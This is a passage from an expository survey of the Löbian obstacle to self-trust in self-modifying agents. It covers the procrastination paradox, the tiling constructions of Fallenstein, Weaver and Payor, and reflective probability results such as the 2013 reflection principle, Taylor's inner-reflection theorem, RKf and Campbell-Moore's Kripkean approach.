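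Stating the trust as one general claim does not help. Suppose T proves ∀b (□S(b) → S(b)), where ∀b means "for every b". A proof of ∀b S(b) yields a proof of each S(b), and T can verify this, so T proves □∀b S(b) → ∀b □S(b). T therefore proves □∀b S(b) → ∀b S(b) and, by Löb's theorem, ∀b S(b). So the parent can trust the child's proofs in this way only if it can already prove, for every action open to the child, that G follows if the child takes it. But the child was supposed to find out for itself which actions work.

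Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* describes a more realistic agent that has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component may suggest another action, along with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise. Anyone who believes that T is sound can see that this agent does at least as well as its default, but the agent cannot use that argument to approve a child of the same design. If T could prove that every action it proves to be at least as good as the default really is, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that *all* actions are at least as good as the default. This is absurd, because it would mean that no action the child could take is worse than doing nothing.

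A Gödel machine, which is an agent of this type, faces a further problem because its default is to remain a Gödel machine. To prove that a rewrite is better than no rewrite, it must put an upper limit on how well its unchanged self would do. But it cannot rule out that its axioms are inconsistent, in which case its unchanged self could "prove" that any action is worth taking, including the best one available. The machine therefore cannot prove an action strictly better than its default if a lucky later choice could make up for the delay. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it cannot do so for any action, which is slightly too strong, because in the lever example even the best later choice cannot recover the rewards lost while waiting.

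### The procrastination paradox

Giving the agent an extra axiom that its successors' proofs are trustworthy makes its theory inconsistent. The diagonal lemma allows a theory to contain such an axiom about itself, but the inconsistency then follows from the second incompleteness theorem. Fallenstein and Soares also explain the problem without relying on the details of formal proof.

Suppose an agent wants a button pressed at some time and does not care when. At each step it can press the button, or wait and face the same choice at the next step with the same code. It presses by default, and waits only if it can prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing. The agent reasons that if it waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed even if it waits again. Because it trusts its own proofs, it concludes that the button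 will get pressed either way, so it waits. Every later step is the same, so the button never gets pressed.

Each agent's guarantee depends on the next agent's guarantee, and no agent in the sequence provides one of its own. If there were a known final step, the reasoning would be valid, because the agent at that step could not rely on a later one and would press the button. The earlier agents would then have been right to wait.

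An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, does press the button. It cannot prove that its later proofs are trustworthy, so it cannot prove that waiting is safe. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as what prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC. A remedy for the obstacle must let an agent approve sensible rewrites but not endless delay.

### Weaker successors and endless sequences

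One remedy is to give the child weaker axioms than the parent. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axioms "if T₀ proves S, then S" for every sentence S, and build each later theory from the one before it in the same way. A parent that uses T₇ can carry out step 3 for a child that uses T₆. But after seven rewrites the agent is down to T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite by this argument. An agent that starts at T₁₀₀₀ and rewrites itself once a day reaches T₀ in less than three years.

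Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory proves that the next one's theorems are true, but only for theorems of a certain form. The agent can move from each theory to the next without ever reaching the end. The allowed form is "for every number m, the property ψ holds of m", where a computer can check ψ for any given m. "The agent has not destroyed the world by time m, for every m" has this form. "Someone will eventually press the button" does not, because no amount of waiting could refute it. The procrastination argument requires each theory to prove that the next is right about the button statement, so it does not apply to this sequence.

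Fallenstein and Soares extend this to expected utility by discounting, giving later rewards smaller weights whose sum is finite. An action is at least as good as the default if, for every pair of times m and n, the action's weighted reward up to m, plus all the weight that remains after m, is at least the default's weighted reward up to n. Each case is a finite calculation if the rewards and weights are computable fractions, so the whole claim has the required form. Discounting also makes the agent care when it presses the button. For example, if pressing now is worth 1 and pressing at the next step is worth 1/2, waiting is worse.

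### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism uses a single theory for all the agents and leaves one number in it unspecified. In programming, the term describes code written for a type not yet specified. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* introduces the idea through a game. The player starts with a score of one and sees the source code of a program. The player can take the winnings, self-destruct and lose everything, or double the score by letting that program play the next round, when it will see the code of another program and have the same choices. The player should therefore hand over only to a program that will never self-destruct or hand over to one that does. The original proof had a mistake, and Fallenstein's corrected version works as follows.

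Add a constant K to the language of PA, with no axiom saying which number it is. For every statement C(K), add the axiom

if K > 0 and this theory proves C(K), then C(K − 1).

The theory is sound whichever number K stands for. If K is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. Suppose that everything the theory proves is true when K is n, and let K be n + 1. If the theory proves C(K), then C(n), which is C(K − 1), is true by the supposition. The new axioms are therefore true for n + 1, and by induction for every number.

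The agent hands over to a program if the theory proves "this program is safe for the next K steps". To check whether it would hand over to a copy of itself, suppose the copy hands over to some program p. Then the theory proves that p is safe for K steps, so by the new axiom p is safe for K − 1 steps if K is above 0. Handing over takes one step, so the copy is safe for K steps. If K is 0, there is nothing to show. The theory can prove all of this, so the agent accepts the copy. Since the theory is sound for every value of K, any program the agent accepts is safe for any number of steps.

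Löb's theorem does not apply because the theory never infers C(K) from a proof of C(K). The agent loses one step of its guarantee each time, which does no harm when the guarantee is for an unspecified number of steps. But the loss matters for a goal G that does not mention K. If a child proves G, the parent can conclude only "if K > 0, then G". If a child acts on a proof of "if K > 5, then G", the parent can conclude only "if K > 6, then G". Each parent must accept a weaker claim than its child does, and with ordinary numbers the sequence ends, as it did with T₇.

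### Weaver's assertible sentences

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) begins with a problem that arises even when a machine doesn't rewrite its own code. The machine is allowed to perform an action once it has verified a sentence A. It builds an assistant that uses the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can't infer A from this report, so it has to get the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

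We could change the rule so that the machine may also act once it has verified "A is provable". Weaver shows that this isn't enough. The machine might prove "A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. Or the rule might require "A(n) for every n" when the machine can prove only that A(n) is provable for every n. For example, a theory can prove that, for every number g, it proves "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If g does not code such a proof, a calculation establishes this. If g does, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. But the theory cannot prove the general statement that no g codes such a proof, because that would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

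Weaver's solution adds a predicate "assertible", which means that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. The axioms include "if A, then A is assertible" but not the converse. For sentences about assertibility, Weaver also drops the law of excluded middle, which says that every sentence is either true or false. The system can then handle a liar-like sentence L that denies its own assertibility. L leads to a contradiction, so the system proves not-L, but without the converse it cannot then derive a contradiction from not-L.

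The enlarged system proves a single sentence saying that everything it proves is assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Weaver then lets the machine act on "A is assertible" whenever it could act on A, which solves all the cases above. For instance, the machine can infer from "A is true or A is provable" that A is assertible. Because the machine never concludes A itself, the looser rule needs a separate justification. Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the enlarged system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, or that its assertibility is assertible, and so on. This can fail if the original theory is consistent but unsound. For example, starting from PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

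Delegating actions to a second agent is harder, because the parent must endorse every judgment the child will make. Suppose the child acts when it can prove that its action makes G assertible. The parent can show only that it is *assertible* that G is assertible, so it must accept one more layer of assertibility than the child does. Weaver avoids running out of layers by adding constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. The first agent accepts κ₁ layers, its successor κ₂, and so on. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these equations, because they would have to decrease forever. But any finite number of the equations has a solution, so adding them all creates no contradiction.

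Weaver calls this construction nonstandard and thinks the problem, as currently posed, probably has no standard solution. The construction also allows procrastination. It requires the parent to know that the child will act in some way, but activating the next agent counts as acting. An endless line of agents that each only activate the next could therefore satisfy every agent's criterion without achieving G. Weaver also suggests a simpler arrangement, in which the second agent is allowed to prove theorems but not to act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean barring it from rewriting part of its code.

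### Logics of belief without the obstacle

The obstacle also affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief that philosophers and game theorists use. Ahrenbach (2024) points out in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that Löb's theorem holds for an agent's beliefs if the agent can form self-referential sentences and belief meets the same three derivability conditions as provability. For beliefs, the third condition is positive introspection, which means that if the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it.

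The usual logic of belief, KD45, meets all three conditions and adds an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. Adding self-reference makes this logic inconsistent. The agent believes the axiom, so by Löb's theorem it also believes 0 = 1, which the axiom rules out. A theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1 for the same reason. The standard logics of knowledge, S4 and S5, become inconsistent more directly. They have an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, so by Löb's theorem the agent knows every sentence.

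Ahrenbach presents two logics that avoid the obstacle, and argues for removing one of the problematic axioms. Ahrenbach leaves dropping the axiom that knowledge is true for future work, because doing so conflicts with how philosophers have always understood knowledge. The natural alternative is to drop positive introspection, since Ahrenbach insists on self-reference and the other two conditions are part of every normal modal logic. People plausibly have beliefs that they don't know about. But an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of PA cannot give up introspection, because PA proves □A → □□A for every sentence A. A Löb-safe logic can therefore describe only an agent whose beliefs come from something other than proof in a fixed theory like PA.

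### Requiring that a proof will exist

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) changes what the parent has to prove. It describes a program that can be asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. The program should say yes to the chocolate and accept a wide range of successors, but every later program in the chain must also take the chocolate.

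We call a program X good if every program in every finite chain of successors starting with X takes the chocolate. So a good program takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The obvious design, Bot, takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good.

Bot cannot accept itself if T is sound. Since Bot takes the chocolate, the claim that Bot is good amounts to

∀Y (□Good(Y) → Good(Y)).

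Bot needs a proof of this statement to accept itself. Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate, so that Good(Y) is plainly false. The statement then implies that T does not prove Good(Y), which means that T is consistent. If T proved its own consistency, T would be inconsistent.

Payor changes the definition of a good program. Under the new definition, X is good if it takes the chocolate and, for each successor it accepts, T *proves* that the successor is good in the same sense:

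New(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate, and ∀Y (X accepts Y → □New(Y)).

This definition refers to itself, but only inside □, so the diagonal lemma supplies a formula that satisfies it. NewBot takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when □New(Y). For NewBot, the second half of the definition becomes

∀Y (□New(Y) → □New(Y)),

which is trivially true. T therefore proves New(NewBot), and NewBot accepts itself.

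If T is sound, NewBot is also safe. NewBot accepts a successor only if T proves that the successor meets the new definition, and since T is sound, the successor does meet it. The successor therefore takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that T proves to meet the definition, so the same argument applies along the whole chain. This argument uses the soundness of T, which NewBot cannot prove. NewBot can prove only that each successor will come with a proof, which is enough under the new definition. NewBot also accepts Bot and everything that Bot accepts, including some programs of a different design.

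NewBot still rejects some programs that seem harmless. One such program accepts Y when it finds a proof that there is a proof that Y is good. For NewBot to accept this program, T would have to prove □□New(Y) → □New(Y) for every Y. If Y refuses chocolate, this formula means that T is inconsistent if it proves its own inconsistency. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it proves its own inconsistency, which a sound theory does not do. Payor concludes that the change does not give the agent a general ability to trust its own theory.

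Payor also calls the method brittle and specific to this problem, because it depends on adding a □ just before a step at which the successor will search for proofs anyway. Ideally, a better underlying theory of self-trust would produce the change without anyone designing it by hand. Payor credits the idea to a commenter named Giles, who suggested it thirteen years earlier.

The goal matters too. Each program takes the chocolate in its own turn, so none can leave it to the next. But suppose we call a program good if it presses a button or hands over to a successor that T proves to be good. A program that never presses and always hands over to a copy of itself is then good exactly when T proves that it is good. This makes "this program is good" a Henkin sentence, and Löb showed that T proves every such sentence. So T proves that the program is good, although nobody ever presses the button.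 Requiring that a proof will exist does not prevent procrastination when the goal allows delay.

In the comments on the post, one reader objected that equations like the one defining New usually have infinitely many solutions, so an agent built with one solution might trust exact copies of itself but reject agents built with another. Payor replied that this equation was safe because New refers to itself only inside a proof claim. The reader then withdrew the objection, since Löb's theorem shows that all the solutions are provably equivalent. Suppose New₁ and New₂ both satisfy the equation, and let E be the sentence "New₁ and New₂ apply to the same programs". If T proves E, then T proves New₁(Y) exactly when it proves New₂(Y). The two definitions differ only in those proof claims, so E follows. T can carry out this argument, so it proves □E → E, and by Löb's theorem it proves E. Löb's theorem,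 which also stops Bot from accepting itself, therefore guarantees that agents built with different solutions can trust each other.

### Do limits on proof length help?

Payor suspects that the obstacle arises because a proof of fixed length has to guarantee the soundness of later proofs of any length. Capping the length of the child's proofs does not alone remove the obstacle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a bounded version of Löb's theorem, taken from Andrew Critch. Write □ₖA for "T proves A with a proof of length at most k", and let φ(k) be a statement about the number k. If T proves that □ₖφ(k) → φ(k) holds for all sufficiently large k, then for all sufficiently large k, T proves φ(k) within length k. A parent that uses one general argument to justify trusting capped proofs therefore faces much the same problem.

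Trust limited to one sentence P and a fixed proof length k is always possible, because T proves "if P has a proof of length at most k, then P". The proof works by checking every string of up to k symbols. If one of them is a proof of P, then T proves P. If none is, T proves that P has no proof that short. In both cases the implication follows. But the number of strings grows exponentially with k, so this method is no use for proofs of realistic length. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the conclusion's proof must be than the premise's in a bounded Löb's theorem. A good bound with explicit constants would tell us how long the proofs in such arguments need to be.

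Other researchers ask for less than proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Löbian obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, and requires only approximate trust over a limited number of steps. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But such agents can still face the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares note that it affects one system of probabilistic self-trust in almost the same form.

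## Can an agent hold accurate probabilities about its own probabilities?

No prediction of the button program is accurate, because the program acts on the prediction. A coherent agent also cannot know its own probability for every sentence, which is a weaker requirement. Knowing a probability here means that if the agent gives a sentence a probability of 0.2, it is certain that the number is 0.2, perhaps because it looked the number up in memory.

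Let P be the probabilities the agent really has, and let Pr be the symbol for them in the agent's own language. Then "Pr(φ) < 0.3" is a sentence, and the agent can give it a probability like any other. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence W with

W ↔ Pr(W) < 0.3.

This formalizes "you assign this statement a probability less than 30%". Suppose the agent is coherent and always certain of the exact values of its own probabilities.

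- If P(W) is below 0.3, the agent is certain that Pr(W) < 0.3. That claim is equivalent to W, so P(W) = 1.
- If P(W) is 0.3 or more, the agent is certain that Pr(W) is not below 0.3. So P(W) = 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction. The argument assumes only coherence and self-knowledge. Unlike Caie's accuracy argument, it does not depend on how we score beliefs, because it does not use whether W is true.

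### Knowing a probability to any number of decimal places

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that a coherent agent has to give up very little of this self-knowledge. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* presented the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem: a language cannot contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a symbol for its own probabilities. Their reflection principle is that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

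if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

An agent with P(φ) = 0.62 is therefore certain that its probability lies between 0.61 and 0.63, and also between 0.6199 and 0.6201. It may be unsure only whether the value is exactly 0.62. In the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano calls this a modest limitation and compares it to programming, where it is unwise to rely on two decimal numbers being exactly equal.

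The principle also has a converse:

if P(a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

To see why, suppose P(φ) were above b. The agent would then be certain that Pr(φ) is above b, so it would assign zero probability to Pr(φ) being between a and b. The same argument works if P(φ) is below a. So if the agent assigns nonzero probability to Pr(φ) being in some range, endpoints included, then P(φ) is in that range.

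If P(W) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain of this, and hence certain of W. If P(W) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain of that, and hence certain that W is false. Both cases are contradictory, so P(W) must be exactly 0.3. This value is consistent with the principle. The agent is certain that Pr(W) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but no open interval that ends at 0.3 contains 0.3, so the agent never becomes certain whether Pr(W) is below 0.3. Since W is equivalent to Pr(W) < 0.3, the agent gives a probability of 0.3 to Pr(W) being below 0.3 and 0.7 to it being at or above 0.3.

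The agent is accurate about its own probability, to within any margin it can name, but this does not make it right about W. Its probability is 0.3, which is not less than 0.3, so W is false.

The paradox would return if the principle used weak inequalities, so that whenever a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, the agent is certain that a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b. If P(W) = 0.3, we could set both a and b to 0.3. The agent would then be certain that Pr(W) is exactly 0.3, and therefore that W is false.

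### Certainty about a falsehood

The remaining imprecision matters most for probabilities of 0 and 1. Let E be a sentence with

E ↔ Pr(E) < 1.

Let E be the sentence "P(E) < 1". If P(E) were below 1, the agent would be certain of this by the reflection principle, and therefore certain of E, which is a contradiction. So P(E) = 1, which makes E false, and the agent is certain of a false sentence about itself. It cannot discover the mistake, because it would have to recognise that P(E) is exactly 1, and the principle guarantees only that it can rule out each particular fraction below 1, such as 0.99 or 0.999.

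The agent is therefore certain that Pr(E) is less than 1, and also certain that the shortfall is less than 1/10, less than 1/100, and so on. No ordinary number can equal this shortfall, but some models of arithmetic contain "infinite" elements, and 1 divided by such an element is positive but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. The agent puts all its probability on models that contain these elements.

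*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) points out that the 2013 system thereby violates the Gaifman condition. Under this condition, the probability that some number has a property must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of 0, 1, …, n has it. The agent is certain that Pr(E) is at most 1 − 1/k for some positive whole number k, because it is certain that Pr(E) is below 1. Yet for every n, it gives probability 0 to the claim that such a k exists among the numbers up to n, so the limit is 0, while the condition requires it to be 1.

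### Where Löb's argument stops

Löb's theorem might seem to be a problem for an agent that can trust its own judgments. The converse of the reflection principle implies that if the agent assigns any nonzero probability to being certain of a sentence, it is certain of that sentence. A proof system with a comparable rule could prove anything.

qmaurmann (2014), in *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic*, found where the argument breaks down. Let S be any sentence, and let L be a sentence equivalent to "if Pr(L) > 0, then Pr(S) = 1". Suppose that P(L) > 0.

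1. By the reflection principle, the agent is certain that Pr(L) > 0.
2. If L holds and Pr(L) > 0, then Pr(S) = 1. So the agent gives Pr(S) = 1 at least as much probability as L, which is more than 0.
3. By the converse, P(S) = 1.

We have shown that if P(L) > 0, then P(S) = 1. This is what L means, so the next step in Löb's proof is to conclude L. The agent cannot take that step here, because L is equivalent to "Pr(L) is exactly 0 or Pr(S) is exactly 1", and the reflection principle never makes the agent certain of an exact value. If the agent is less than certain of S, it gives L a probability of 0, although L is true.

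The argument still fails if we allow a small margin of error. We can replace "exactly 1" with "more than 0.99", but one step requires a strict inequality for L and another requires a weak one, and qmaurmann found no choice of inequalities that satisfies both.

### Why such an assignment exists

The existence proof represents each assignment of probabilities as a point in a cube with one dimension for each of the language's infinitely many sentences. The point's coordinate in each dimension is the probability of that sentence, a number between 0 and 1. Let T be a consistent theory, such as ZFC, whose axioms do not mention Pr, and let K be the set of coherent assignments, over the language with Pr added, that give T's axioms probability 1.

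K is non-empty, since we can put all the probability on one model of T. It is convex, because any weighted average of two coherent assignments is coherent. It is also closed. A sequence of assignments converges if the probability of each sentence converges, and each coherence condition involves only a few sentences, so it still holds in the limit.

Kakutani's theorem needs a compact set in infinite dimensions, where being closed and bounded, as in finite dimensions, is no longer enough. Compact here means that every sequence in the set has a subsequence converging to a point of the set. Tychonoff's theorem shows that the infinite cube is compact, and every closed subset of a compact set is also compact.

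Next we need a map from points to sets. For each assignment P in K, let F(P) be the set of assignments in K that give probability 1 to every statement "a < Pr(φ) < b" for which a < P(φ) < b. These statements describe P as precisely as the reflection principle requires. An assignment in F(P) therefore describes P correctly, but it may describe itself incorrectly. We want a P that belongs to F(P).

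Kakutani's theorem supplies one if F meets three conditions.

- **F(P) is non-empty.** Take a model of T, interpret the symbol Pr in it as P, and put all the probability on that model.
- **F(P) is convex.** If two assignments are both certain of a statement, so is any average of them.
- **The graph of F is closed.** Suppose P₁, P₂, … converge to P, each Qₙ belongs to F(Pₙ), and the Qₙ converge to Q. If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b from some point on. From there on, every Qₙ is certain that a < Pr(φ) < b, so Q is certain of it too.

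The last condition fails with weak inequalities. Suppose P₁, P₂, P₃, … give W probabilities of 0.31, 0.301, 0.3001, …, approaching 0.3. The list for the limit would contain "Pr(W) ≤ 0.3", but none of the earlier lists would. Each Qₙ could therefore meet its own requirements while their limit Q failed to meet this additional one.

The 30% sentence, W, shows how the map works. If P(W) is 0.2, every assignment in F(P) gives W probability 1, and if P(W) is 0.4, every assignment gives it 0. If P(W) is exactly 0.3, the assignments in F(P) include one for each possible probability of W from 0 to 1, including 0.3. The button program that may randomise has the same response function, except that its threshold is different. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the same infinite-dimensional theorem to construct reflective oracles, devices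 that answer questions about programs able to consult them.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that a suitable P exists but gives no method for finding it. No program could compute P exactly, because no program can be fully coherent about arithmetic. The agent's language does not define P either, since Pr is a new symbol with no formula from which the agent could work out its values.

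We could try to improve the assignment by requiring the Gaifman condition, but *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that no formula of arithmetic can define a probability assignment that meets this condition for every sentence of a language containing arithmetic. Such an assignment gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1, so a formula defining it would yield a definition of arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

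The reflection principle also allows several probability assignments for the same sentence. Consider a sentence equivalent to "Pr of this sentence is more than 0.3". As qmaurmann notes, the principle excludes every probability except 0, 0.3 and 1, but does not obviously exclude any of these. Similarly, the yoga teacher's example allows someone to be sure they can do a handstand or sure they can't.

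T's axioms also cannot mention Pr. The proof that F(P) is non-empty interprets Pr as P in a model of T, and an axiom about Pr might be false under that interpretation. This matters for set theory, which has an axiom for each property that its language can express. The proof needs an extra argument to allow such axioms for properties involving Pr.

Yudkowsky did not consider the Löbian obstacle solved. Solving it would require a version of the result that a program can compute, and a demonstration that a self-modifying agent can use it. Stuart Armstrong soon took up the question of whether such an agent could.

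### Inner and outer reflection

The 2013 principle is a fact about the agent, stated from the outside: whenever P(φ) lies between a and b, the agent is certain that it does. This is *outer* reflection. The agent can also consider a corresponding sentence about itself, written in its own language with Pr in place of P:

for all φ, a and b, if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

This is *inner* reflection. An agent may satisfy the outer principle without believing the inner one, just as Peano arithmetic may be consistent without proving its own consistency.

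Jessica Taylor, working with Christiano and Benja Fallenstein, proved that if an agent's probabilities P are coherent and satisfy outer reflection, then P gives probability zero to the sentence "Pr is coherent and inner reflection holds". If we take coherence to include certainty about T's theorems, there is a short proof using the sentence E.

1. Suppose that Pr is coherent, that inner reflection holds, and that Pr(E) < 1.
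2. By inner reflection, Pr(Pr(E) < 1) = 1.
3. Since "Pr(E) < 1" is equivalent to E, coherence gives Pr(E) = 1, which contradicts line 1.
4. So if Pr is coherent and inner reflection holds, then Pr(E) = 1, and E is false.
5. T proves line 4, so the agent is certain of it. But outer reflection also makes the agent certain of E. It must therefore give probability 0 to Pr being coherent and inner reflection holding.

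An agent built to the 2013 design is both coherent and reflective, but is certain that it is not both. Taylor notes that weaker combinations are possible. One coherent assignment satisfies outer reflection and assigns probability 1 to its own coherence. Another assigns probability 1 to its own coherence and to inner reflection, but does not satisfy outer reflection.

The result ended a plan for strengthening an agent's trust in itself. Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein had hoped to find an agent that gave its own reflection principle some positive probability. The agent could then condition on that principle, and repeat the process to trust itself more. But conditioning on a claim means dividing by its probability, which is impossible if that probability is 0.

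A weaker inner principle with a small margin ε might avoid the problem. Under this principle, if a < Pr(φ) < b, then the agent gives a probability above 1 − ε to the claim that a − ε < Pr(φ) < b + ε. For any particular φ, a and b, an agent with outer reflection is certain of this. If it gave any probability to a counterexample, it would also give some probability to Pr(φ) lying between a and b. By the converse principle, P(φ) would then lie in that range, endpoints included, so the agent would be certain that a − ε < Pr(φ) < b + ε. By outer reflection, it would also be certain that it gives this claim a probability above 1 − ε, so the counterexample would have probability zero.

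But this argument handles one sentence at a time. A useful principle would cover all sentences at once, as inner reflection does. A preliminary argument, using a more elaborate liar sentence based on a response function that never comes close to a fixed point, suggests that this is impossible when ε is small.

### Which principles can an agent believe about itself?

Philosophers have approached the same question through axioms. A theory of probability is type-free if its probability symbol applies to sentences that contain that symbol. In *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024) propose a basic theory of this kind called RKf. It contains the usual laws for adding probabilities and a rule called Necessitation, by which the theory proves Pr(φ) = 1 whenever it proves φ.

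They give up Factivity, the principle that if Pr(φ) = 1, then φ. Factivity is inconsistent with Necessitation. If Pr(E) were 1, Factivity would give E, which says that Pr(E) is less than 1. So Pr(E) must be less than 1, which proves E. Necessitation then gives Pr(E) = 1, a contradiction. Giving up Factivity is reasonable for degrees of belief, since people can be certain of things that are false. The 2013 agent also violates Factivity, because it is certain of E.

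RKf also becomes inconsistent if we add the introspection axiom "if Pr(φ) = 1, then Pr(Pr(φ) = 1) = 1", which means that an agent that is certain of something is certain that it is certain. With this axiom, if Pr(E) were 1, the agent would be certain that Pr(E) = 1, and hence that E is false, while also being certain of E. So Pr(E) must be less than 1. But this proves E, so Necessitation gives Pr(E) = 1, which is a contradiction.

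This argument applies Necessitation to a conclusion drawn from the new axiom, so it assumes that the agent is certain of what follows from that axiom. It therefore does not show that introspection must be false of the agent. The same gap separates outer and inner reflection. Cieśliński and colleagues leave open whether every instance of introspection could be true in some model of RKf. They do show that RKf is consistent with the reverse principle as an axiom, which says that if the agent is certain that it is certain of φ, then it is certain of φ.

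A theory also cannot establish general trust in its own proofs. Necessitation gives a sentence probability 1 once the theory has proved it, but no consistent theory that extends RKf can prove the general statement "whatever this theory proves has probability 1". It cannot even prove the single case "if this theory proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 has probability 1". The theory proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0, so if it could prove this case, it could also prove that it does not prove 0 = 1. It would then have proved its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

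RKf assumes only that probabilities add up for finitely many alternatives. A stronger version, RKσ, includes the Gaifman condition. RKσ is consistent but ω-inconsistent, meaning it proves that some number has a property while also proving of each particular number that it does not. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as plain inconsistency, so they recommend RKf and give up the Gaifman condition as a general law. The 2013 assignment also violates this condition.

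One result bears directly on agents that think about their future selves. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed that your present probability for φ, on the supposition that your future probability for φ will be a, should also be a. Applied to the present moment, the rule becomes

Pr(φ given that Pr(φ) = a) = a,

which van Fraassen regarded as uncontroversial. But adding it to RKf produces a contradiction. Suppose the agent gives some probability to Pr(E) = 1. On that supposition the rule requires E to have probability 1, but E is false if Pr(E) = 1, so its probability must be 0. The agent must therefore give no probability to Pr(E) = 1, which makes it certain of E. By Necessitation, it is also certain that Pr(E) = 1.

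The version about the future is little better. If an agent accepts RKf and follows van Fraassen's rule, it cannot be certain today that its probabilities will be the same tomorrow, even if it receives no new evidence overnight and they will in fact be the same. An agent that doesn't change its own code therefore cannot both defer fully to its future self and be sure that its future self will agree with it.

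### Leaving some probabilities undecided

Campbell-Moore drops the assumption that every sentence has a single probability and extends Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which evaluates sentences in stages. Sentences that do not mention truth or probability come first. Once the process has evaluated a sentence φ, it can evaluate "φ is true", then "'φ is true' is true", and so on.

To include probability, Campbell-Moore evaluates sentences at several possible worlds and gives the agent a distribution over those worlds. In one example, an urn holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. Suppose it is blue. The agent then gives probability 1/2 to the world where the ball is blue and 1/2 to the world where it is red. The first stage of evaluation settles whether "the ball is blue" is true in each world, the second settles that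 this sentence has probability 1/2, and the third settles that the agent is certain of that probability.

Each stage adds verdicts and never withdraws any, so the process eventually reaches a fixed point, where a further stage adds nothing. Some sentences may still have no verdict. Suppose the agent gives equal probability to three worlds, and the process has found φ true in one and false in another but has reached no verdict in the third. The probability of φ is at least 1/3 and at most 2/3. The process therefore finds "Pr(φ) ≥ 0.3" true and "Pr(φ) ≥ 0.7" false, but reaches no verdict on "Pr(φ) ≥ 0.5".

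If we start with no verdicts, the process never settles W, because it needs W's probability before it can evaluate W. We therefore know only that W's probability is somewhere from 0 to 1.

Under Campbell-Moore's rules, a disjunction is true only if one of its halves is true. "W or not W" is therefore also classed as neither true nor false, and its probability also ranges from 0 to 1. So not every tautology has probability 1 in this construction. "0 = 0 or W" still does, because its first half is true.

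In exchange, the agent can have introspection and satisfy the Gaifman condition. Campbell-Moore restates introspection using a truth predicate: if it is true that Pr(φ) is at least a, then the agent is certain that Pr(φ) is at least a. This holds whenever the agent is certain which distribution over worlds it has. It causes no contradiction for W, because neither "Pr(W) ≥ 0.3" nor its negation counts as true. The Gaifman condition holds for the upper and lower ends of each range if the agent's distribution over worlds is countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of a sequence of mutually exclusive alternatives holds is the sum of their probabilities, even when the sequence is infinite.

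In the excerpt from their paper that MIRI published, Christiano and colleagues object to leaving sentences undefined for two reasons. Such languages have no predicate for testing whether a sentence is undefined, and many useful properties that involve self-reference become undefined along with the paradoxes. Campbell-Moore's final model partly answers the first objection, because it contains the true statement that neither W nor its negation is true, but the agent it describes is not certain of that statement. The second objection is more serious for a program that has to act, because a program that compares a probability with a threshold cannot use "somewhere from 0 to 1".

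Campbell-Moore's thesis also develops a revision theory, which keeps classical logic and gives every sentence a single probability. The theory repeatedly reinterprets Pr based on the previous interpretation, and continues this sequence beyond every finite stage. However, it offers no satisfactory way to pick one of these interpretations as the correct one.

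## Can a computer program learn to predict itself?

An agent with the 2013 probabilities is coherent and knows each of them to any number of decimal places, but no program can compute those probabilities. But a program can start with poor probabilities and keep improving them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that does this for every sentence of arithmetic, including sentences about the algorithm's own probabilities. A process that meets the paper's criterion for doing this well is called a logical inductor.

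*Math for AI safety* points out that an agent that searches for proofs within a fixed budget can only sort statements into two categories, those it proves in time and those it doesn't. A logical inductor also assigns a probability to every statement it has not yet proved or refuted.

### A market in sentences

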